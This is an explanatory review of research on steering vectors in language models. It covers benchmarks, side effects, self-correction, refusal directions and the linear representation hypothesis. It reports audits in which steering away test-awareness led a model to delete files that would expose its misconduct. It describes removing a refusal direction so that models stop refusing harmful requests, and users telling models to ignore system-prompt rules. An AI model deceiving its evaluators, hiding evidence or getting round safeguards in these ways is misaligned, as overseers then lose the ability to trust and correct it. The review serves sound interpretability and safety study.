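A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers can use one of those directions as a steering vector.

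The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.239 means that fewer than a quarter of the answers steered with difference in means passed all three tests. For prompting, the share must have been at least 44 percent.

The same difference-in-means vectors detected concepts very well. Given one text with the concept and one without, they scored the text with the concept higher about 94 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for a judge model asked directly and 70 percent for the SAE directions. A direction can therefore be good for detecting a concept but poor for steering a model to produce it.

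Two features of the design probably lowered steering's scores. The team used layers that already had labelled SAEs and did not search for the best layer for each concept. Difference in means scored roughly twice as high at the earlier layer of each model as at the later one. The concepts also came from automatic SAE labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas.

### Training better vectors

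Several of the same researchers then tried to close the gap. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspected that BiPO fails at drastic changes because it keeps the steered model close to the original. A mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming is something the original model finds very unlikely. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), drops that constraint. For a question *q*, a response *r*₊ with the concept and a response *r*₋ without it, training increases

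(*β* / |*r*₊|) log *p*(*r*₊ | *q*, *dv*) − (1 / |*r*₋|) log *p*(*r*₋ | *q*, *dv*)

The strength *d* is a random positive number at each step, and |*r*| is the length of a response in tokens. The weight *β* is at least 1 and grows as the unsteered model assigns *r*₊ a lower probability relative to *r*₋. A second term trains the vector for suppression by removing the vector's direction from the activations and rewarding the response without the concept.

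The next table shows AxBench scores for prompting and for two kinds of trained vector. "Plain" training only makes responses that contain the concept more likely.

| Model | Prompt | Plain vector | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
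| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 |

RePS beat the prompt at only one layer of the smallest model. BiPO vectors scored far lower, at about 0.2 on all four Gemma 2 layers. The Gemma 3 rows are based on fewer concepts and longer answers, so they can't be compared with the rows above them.

The "plain" column shows that a badly tuned vector can make steering look useless, much as a lazy prompt can make it look good. AxBench had included much the same kind of vector, trained on the same objective, and it averaged 0.026. With random strengths during training and a more careful search over settings, this kind of vector averaged 0.65 on the same four layers.

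Prompting also worked better than steering for keeping a concept out of the answers, unless the user tried to override the prompt. Wu and colleagues took 20 simple rules of the kind that developers put in system prompts and had users tell the model to disregard them. On Gemma 3 27B, the vector scored 0.734 for suppression, while the better of two prompts scored 0.275. Prompts did worse on the larger models, which are better at following instructions, including the instruction to ignore earlier ones. A vector is not part of the text, so it is not an instruction that the user can tell the model to ignore. When the attack instead filled the prompt with examples of rule-breaking, a system prompt placed after the user's message worked about as well as the vector.

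### Many preferences at once

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (July 2026), Subbiah, Hall and McKeown built vectors for 36 writing preferences in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone and words in capitals were among the easiest to produce. Rhyme, screenplay format and the third person were among the hardest. The result for capitals conflicts with the finding of Fan's group that formatting was harder to steer than personas, so it is still unsafe to generalize about which properties steer well.

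Many vectors had weaker effects when Subbiah and colleagues applied them to writing summaries and emails instead of the short questions used to build them. Combining vectors weakened the effects more than changing the task did. With two vectors, the average score for showing a trait fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combination. With four, most methods produced either no sign of the traits or their opposites. The study did not compare steering with prompting, but a prompt can list four preferences in one sentence.

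The evidence favours a good prompt over steering for adding a topic or style to a capable model's answers. Trained vectors come much closer to matching prompts than averaged ones do, and they have an advantage over prompts when users try to override instructions. But the most recent of these comparisons is from May 2025 and covers models only up to 27 billion parameters. Today's leading models follow prompts much better. The Gemini evidence suggests that this should make prompting harder to beat, though nobody has shown it directly for these models.

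### Side effects that knowledge tests miss

Earlier checks for damage relied mostly on MMLU. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, looked much more widely. They applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, aiming to change harmfulness, hallucination or bias, and measured the effects on 17 datasets. Their measure of unintended change, which they call entanglement, is

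√( average of (steered score − unsteered score)² )

over the datasets that the vector was not meant to affect. Squaring keeps a gain of 10 points on one dataset from cancelling a loss of 10 on another.

Steering barely changed reasoning, with entanglement below 2 percent, so a capability test would have shown little damage. Social behaviours such as sycophancy and trying to prolong the conversation worsened most, with a 76 percent drop in score in the worst case. Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions to the left in Gemma 2 and to the right in Llama 3.1. In one setting it also made Llama more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests.

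Anyone who deploys a steering vector therefore has to test seemingly unrelated behaviours on the exact model they are using. Siu and colleagues compared steering methods only with each other, so their results do not show that a prompt with the same effect would do less harm.

### Resistance to steering

Larger models sometimes recover from steering while the vector is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked five models to explain ordinary subjects while adding an SAE direction for something irrelevant. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability and steered it towards body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well.

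Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8 percent of all steered answers the new attempt was better. The four smaller models stayed below 1 percent. There were no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers. Telling the 70B model to get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised the rate of successful correction from 3.8 to 14.8 percent.

This self-correction does not require the model to detect edits to its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an answer that began off topic, it corrected itself 7 to 13.5 percent of the time, more often than the steered model did. Reading the off-topic text seems to be enough to trigger the restart. Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. Under the same steering, answers improved about twice as much after the model corrected itself as after the researchers supplied an on-topic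 opening of the same length.

A rate of 3.8 percent is not a great obstacle in itself, although it excludes any recovery that is not explicit in the model's output. The concern is that better models may recover more easily. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a post from April 2026, argues that steering with a single vector works only within a range of strengths, below which the model recovers and above which it becomes incoherent. Easier recovery could eliminate that range.

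The author tested this on Google's Gemma 3 models by asking what kind of bird a caracara is (a falcon). The vector was "owl" minus "hawk", taken from a sentence about the bird, and the author used five easy coding questions to check for damage. Steering could make the small models answer "owl" while they still coded acceptably, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two more questions, tried on the three smaller models, it also became harder to change the answer without damaging the model as size increased.

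Several readers replied that the method, which used one contrast pair per question, was too crude to support the conclusion. One recommended steering at more layers. Another suggested that larger models arrange concepts along more complicated surfaces, so adding a straight vector pushes the activations to values they never normally take. A third had steered Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters with a different method and reported no clear decline in effectiveness as size increased. The author agreed that a specific false fact is probably an unusually hard target for steering, since large models may store well-known facts redundantly across many layers, but argued that a safety plan is weak if it needs a new steering method for every generation of models.

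The RePS results also count against the strong version of the argument. Trained vectors added concepts to the answers of Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters while keeping the answers fluent. That is easier than making a model assert something it otherwise treats as false. The post is better supported as a warning about changing what a model treats as true, which is what the main safety use of steering does.

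### Making a test seem real

Developers audit a model before release by placing it in situations where it could misbehave, but recent models often write that the situation is probably a test. Their good behaviour is then weak evidence of how they will behave in real use. Telling the model that the scenario is real may only give it another sign of a test. Steering can weaken the model's representation of being tested without changing the prompt.

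Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes such an experiment. In 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, it never did, and it said it suspected a test more than 80 percent of the time. The auditors then subtracted vectors related to being tested. Some were SAE directions, and others came from contrast pairs, such as a description of an AI "undergoing testing" and one of an AI talking to a user.

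Every vector reduced the suspicion the model voiced. Some also caused misbehaviour, in at most 8 to 9 percent of scenarios. In one scenario, the model deleted files that would have exposed its misconduct. Ten random SAE directions of the same length as the chosen ones caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model's activations does not by itself explain the result. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 percent of the scenarios without steering.

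The effect depended heavily on the test. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic concluded that the model's good conduct depended partly on recognising tests, but also reflected a real improvement over its predecessor.

That inference is less reliable if subtracting the vector also impairs the model's reasoning or ethical caution, because the audit then tests a different model from the one users will get. Anthropic could not rule out these side effects. In the file-deletion case, the steered model did not reason about the deletion at all, which is unusual when a model misbehaves without steering.

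Anthropic repeated the exercise on later models. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reported "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful instructions. Suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, removing the suspicion removes a safeguard that would also work in real use. Mowshowitz adds that steering lowered voiced suspicion but had much less effect on unvoiced suspicion.

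*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern. Under steering, the model cooperated more with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little, and it misbehaved less than older models did without steering. Anthropic also printed the model's own review of the card, which was less reassuring because it listed a larger rise in deceptive behaviour than in recent models among the issues staff had discussed most.

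By September 2026 the emphasis had shifted away from steering. The section on model internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies on a tool that translates activations into text, and it describes no steering. In one long conversation with a dependent user, the translations described the exchange as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. Such a tool can reveal an unspoken suspicion, but it can't show what the model would have done without that suspicion, which steering tries to determine.

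### Persona vectors in training

Vectors can also help developers monitor unwanted traits. A persona vector is a difference in means for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Projecting a model's activations onto it gives a running measure of the trait, with almost no extra computation and no need for a second model to read the output. The strong detection scores in AxBench support this use. Subbiah and colleagues caution that a vector that transfers badly between tasks may also be an unreliable monitor on text unlike the examples it came from.

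The same vectors can limit the unwanted traits a model learns during fine-tuning. In preventative steering, developers add the vector for an unwanted trait while they train the model, then remove it. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less towards it.

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested this while teaching a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Learning unfamiliar facts can make a model more likely to make up others. The researchers compared preventative steering with ordinary steering against hallucination, applied after training, using each at the strength that returned hallucination to its original level.

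| | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then steering at run time | 37% |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 79% |

Preventative steering also left MMLU accuracy intact, while steering at run time lowered it substantially. Preventative steering still lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 points, and the result comes from one small model. With harmless training data, it barely lowered MMLU scores, so developers could apply it without first knowing whether their data would cause a problem.

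### Steering that users can't see

A steering vector doesn't appear in the conversation, so a developer can use one without users knowing. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would steer Claude Fable 5 this way in a narrow set of cases, to keep it from helping develop frontier AI models. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, a commentary on the release, the company reversed the decision within 48 hours after strong criticism. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go to an older model, and the user is told.

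## Using steering to test how a model represents a concept

Anthropic's audits relied on the subtracted vectors standing for "this is a test" and nothing broader. Many other claims about the inner workings of language models rest on the same kind of inference:

1. Adding a vector makes a behaviour more likely.
2. Random vectors of the same length do not, so the later layers respond to this vector's direction.
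3. The model therefore represents the related concept as this direction.

Experiments can establish that the layers respond to a direction. Using that result to say what the model represents requires interpretation, and most of the disagreement is about that interpretation.

### What steering adds to a probe

A probe (a classifier trained on activations) can succeed by detecting something the model never uses, or something only correlated with the concept. For example, if the harmful requests in its training data are usually longer than the harmless ones, the probe may detect length instead of harm and still score well on similar data. Steering at least shows that the later layers respond to the vector, which is why Turner's group took it as support for linear representation.

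Steering tests how a model's later layers respond to activations that researchers have altered. Adding a large vector may push the activations far from any that text produces, so the layers may respond in ways they never would to text alone. Steering can therefore show what the model is able to do without showing how it normally arrives at its output.

A vector may also combine several concepts, as White's smile vector did. Bhattarai and Alhanai warn that this can happen even when a model represents the target concept as a direction. Better data would reduce the problem, but some mixing may be unavoidable, because models seem to fit more concepts into their activations than there are dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a minimal example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. Three directions in a plane cannot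 all be at right angles to each other. If they are 120 degrees apart, moving the activation by 1 along one of them also moves it by −0.5 along each of the others. With thousands of dimensions, the interference between any two concepts can be much smaller, but there are also many more concepts.

Different vectors can also have the same effect. Suppose activations have two entries and the later layers use only the first. Adding (2, 0), (2, 5) or (2, −3) then produces identical text, so no test of behaviour could reveal which of them is the model's direction for the concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for this problem with five traits in two models. Even across varied prompts, the models' behaviour did not distinguish the original vectors from versions with an added component at right angles to them, or from vectors made by other methods.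 The paper calls the limitation "representational, not functional", meaning that the vectors still steer the model, but their success does not show which direction represents the concept.

Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, compared steering vectors with the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. If a vector encodes a concept, the dictionary entry for that concept should appear when the vector is broken down into entries. Across 950 concepts, four ways of making vectors and five layers of a small Gemma 2 model, the matching entry was among the top 20 at most 0.4 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. This casts doubt on treating a vector as the concept in its label, but the fault may lie with the dictionaries instead. The test assumes that their entries match the concepts, and AxBench gave some reason to doubt that.

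A steered model's choices can also be misleading, because the vector may push it towards one answer whatever the question. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), researchers steered a 32-billion-parameter model along a direction for pain and asked it to choose between buttons. When the harmful button was also described as bringing relief, the model chose it about twice as often as under a typical random vector. The researchers also asked which button was better and which was worse, and on 52 percent of prompts the steered model named the harmful button both times. Without steering, it always called the harmless button better and the harmful one worse. The researchers therefore did not interpret the steered model's choices as a preference for harm.

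### The refusal direction

The best-known case of this inference is Arditi, Obeso and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average on 128 harmless ones. They did this at each layer, for each formatting token between the user's instruction and the model's reply, and kept the difference that worked best on separate instructions.

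Adding this vector made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B normally gave answers such as flexibility and strength. With the vector added, it declined to answer, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The CAA vector for refusal, by comparison, had left the average score for free-form answers unchanged. Removing the first vector's direction from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests.

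Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is sufficient for refusal, because adding it produces refusals, and necessary, because removing it prevents them. The result held in every model they tried, which is much broader evidence than most steering claims have. They regarded the work as an existence proof and said their way of finding the direction was probably not the best. They also said the direction's meaning "remains unclear". The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, but the concept it represents could be harm or danger.

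### Refusal or harmfulness?

The steered model called yoga dangerous, which suggests that the steering vector represents harmfulness. But the harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused, so a difference in means between them and the harmless instructions could reflect either harmfulness or refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful instructions that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. At the last token of the instruction, the activations clustered by harmfulness, so a harmful instruction lay near other harmful ones even when the model accepted it. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens, they clustered by whether the model refused. Arditi's group had taken their vectors from those formatting tokens.

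Zhao's group computed a harmfulness vector at the end of the instruction and compared it with the refusal vector. Adding either vector to harmless requests caused refusals, so the group could not distinguish the two by refusal rates alone. They added a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". They called this the reply inversion task because the expected reply to a harmful instruction is now "Certainly" instead of a refusal.

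| Vector added to a harmless instruction | Reply to the instruction | Reply when asked about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers it | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Refuses | "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Refuses | Usually still "No" |

The harmfulness result is the stronger evidence, because a vector that simply made the model refuse would not make it answer "Certainly". The refusal result is harder to interpret, because models also use "No" to refuse. The vector may have left the model's classification of the request unchanged, or it may have pushed the model towards "No" regardless of that classification.

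A reader of the team's post about the paper raised the related objection that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it, so the vector may not control refusal in the full sense. The team replied that the name is mainly functional and that the vector seems to elicit refusal words directly. If so, Gemma's warning about yoga may only be the sort of explanation that usually follows a refusal, and need not mean that the model had come to represent yoga as harmful.

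This design is useful because it tests one vector in two situations where rival interpretations predict different results. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, did something similar with four open models, adding the same vector at the same strength while a model filled in a questionnaire about risk and while it performed a risk-taking task. Using nine ways of making the vectors, they found that largely separate directions controlled the models' answers about themselves and their behaviour. So when a vector makes a model describe itself as cautious, that is poor evidence that researchers have found what makes it act cautiously.

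### How many refusal directions?

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged the claim that there is only one refusal direction. They searched for directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models by gradient descent instead of taking the difference in means. Their trained vectors were more effective than the difference in means at making the models refuse harmless requests.

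They then looked for whole regions of directions that affect refusal. A region of this kind, which they call a concept cone, contains every vector of the form

*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ, with every *λ* at least 0 and not all of them 0

where the vectors *b* are at right angles to each other and have length 1. With *b*₁ = (1, 0) and *b*₂ = (0, 1), for example, the cone is a quarter of the plane, and (0.6, 0.8) should influence refusal just as the two basis vectors do. The coefficients cannot be negative, because a negative one would push against refusal. The team found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions sampled from a cone worked badly, and this happened sooner in smaller models.

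Removing a direction can stop a behaviour even if that direction is not the only one involved. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the activations in later layers also pointed less along the other, because the layers in between mix them. This could explain why removing the original direction stops refusals even though other directions at right angles to it can also produce them.

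They therefore adopted a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either one does not change how far the activations point along the other at any layer. By this test, several refusal directions were independent of the difference in means and of each other, though each new one had a weaker effect than the last. The team also showed that text optimized for the purpose could change how far the activations pointed along one of these directions. This partly answers the worry that no input would ever move the activations along trained directions, although such text is far from ordinary.

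The training data has a weakness, because the team generated the example responses by steering with the original difference in means and then trained every new direction on those same examples. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The different directions also produce similar refusals partly because they were trained to.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, avoided this problem by going back to differences in means and varying the kind of refusal. Some of their 11 categories concerned safety, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others covered requests that a model can't fulfil, such as questions that leave out necessary information or treat the model as a person with a body. In Gemma 2, the vectors for different categories typically had cosine similarities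 of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Ten of the 11 categories shared a pool of harmless prompts, which may explain some of the similarity.

Adding these different vectors had much the same effect. The team steered three models on 200 prompts, half of them harmless. They had chosen the prompts so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmless ones.

| Category used to make the vector | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
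|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hate speech | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Help with crimes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Treating the model as human | 97% | 85% | 100% |
| Requests beyond its abilities | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 94% | 70% | 47% |

The percentages are the shares of harmless prompts that each model refused. Refusals of harmful prompts rose too, so no vector made a model better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. Joad and colleagues describe the result as a single control knob, which is mostly right, but the vector for incomplete requests did not change Qwen's refusal rate. Different vectors are also bound to look alike when refusal rates are near 100 percent. The team also tested weaker steering and found the same tradeoff, though the vectors for non-safety categories reached the ceiling somewhat more gradually.

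The vectors differed more in the wording of the refusals. The vector for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the vector for requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it isn't. In an analysis with sparse autoencoders, a small set of dictionary entries was active across all the categories, and a longer list of others was active in only one or a few. Each vector seems to combine the shared entries with entries for a particular style or subject, which would explain the differences in wording. Some refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests persisted after the safety direction was removed, so that direction is not necessary for refusal in general.

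The experiments covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may separate these mechanisms more. Models do not seem to represent harmfulness as one direction either. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a post that follows the training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, found that directions for different kinds of harm remained distinct but related. One vector is still enough to control refusal of many kinds of request, as originally claimed, but this does not show that the model represents refusal as one direction.

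### One vector for four tasks

All of this work still assumes that a given direction has a stable meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, attacked that assumption. Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, took two tenets of the hypothesis from a July 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic:

- **Composition as addition:** a model represents several concepts together by adding their vectors. Feedback in an informal style is the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal writing.
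- **Intensity as scaling:** the length of a concept's vector represents how strongly the concept is present, or how confident the model is that it is. If a text is probably about Monday but could be about another day, the vector for Monday is shorter.

If both hold, doubling a steering vector's coefficient should give more of the same property, and adding two vectors should give both properties.

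Hewitt trained steering vectors by gradient descent to make example responses more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's output in other ways. In one experiment, a single vector steered a language model towards four different tasks, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. Each task had its own coefficient, which produced that task and none of the others. A stronger push along the same direction therefore produced a different behaviour, which contradicts the idea that scaling a vector only changes how intensely the model expresses a concept.

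In the other experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. This contradicts the assumption that adding two vectors combines their tasks.

Neither result requires anything exotic. The feed-forward steps in a network contain units that respond only once their input passes a threshold, and a few such units are enough. In this invented example, *x* and *y* are the amounts added along two directions, and each task has a score that is cut off at zero:

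| Amounts added (*x*, *y*) | Task A: max(0, *x* − *y*) | Task B: max(0, *y* − *x*) | Task C: max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each vector alone produces its own task, but the two together produce only task C. Thresholds can also make a single direction's effect change with its coefficient, *x*. If one task scores max(0, *x* − 1) − 2 max(0, *x* − 2) and another scores max(0, *x* − 2), a coefficient of 2 produces only the first task and a coefficient of 3 produces only the second.

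One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Gradient descent can search thousands of dimensions for a vector that produces whatever effect the researcher specifies, and the result may exploit quirks of the network without corresponding to anything the model uses. On this view, a vector built to break the linear representation hypothesis is not a counterexample, because the hypothesis is about the concepts a model has learned.

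Hewitt replies that nobody has shown other vectors to be more natural. An average over activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, as is an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Hewitt also claims that trained vectors steer better and damage the text less, which fits the results of RePS and of Wollschläger's group. Hewitt accepts that a precise definition of naturalness that excludes the counterexamples may exist, and invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to provide one.

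The reply is right that a difference in means is not automatically the model's own direction. Its appeal to performance is weaker, because a vector can steer well without being natural, by pushing activations where they never normally go. A better criterion might be whether ordinary text ever moves activations as far along the vector as steering does. Addition also often failed when Subbiah's group combined writing-preference vectors that nobody had designed to fail, although the size of the combined push may partly explain this.

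Hewitt's experiments do not show how common such behaviour is, and he does not deny that models contain a surprising amount of linear structure. Two months earlier, Bhattarai and Alhanai had written that empirical work "overwhelmingly supports" the linear representation hypothesis. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the hypothesis has a strong form, in which models represent all their concepts as directions, and a weak form, in which they represent some of them that way. Successful probes and steering vectors support the weak form, and Hewitt points out that his results are compatible with it. He objects to relying on linearity as a general rule in interpretability and safety work.

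If only the weak form is true, researchers have to establish linearity separately for each concept. A vector that works at a coefficient of 1 may not produce a stronger version of the same effect at 3, and researchers have to test two vectors together even if each works alone.
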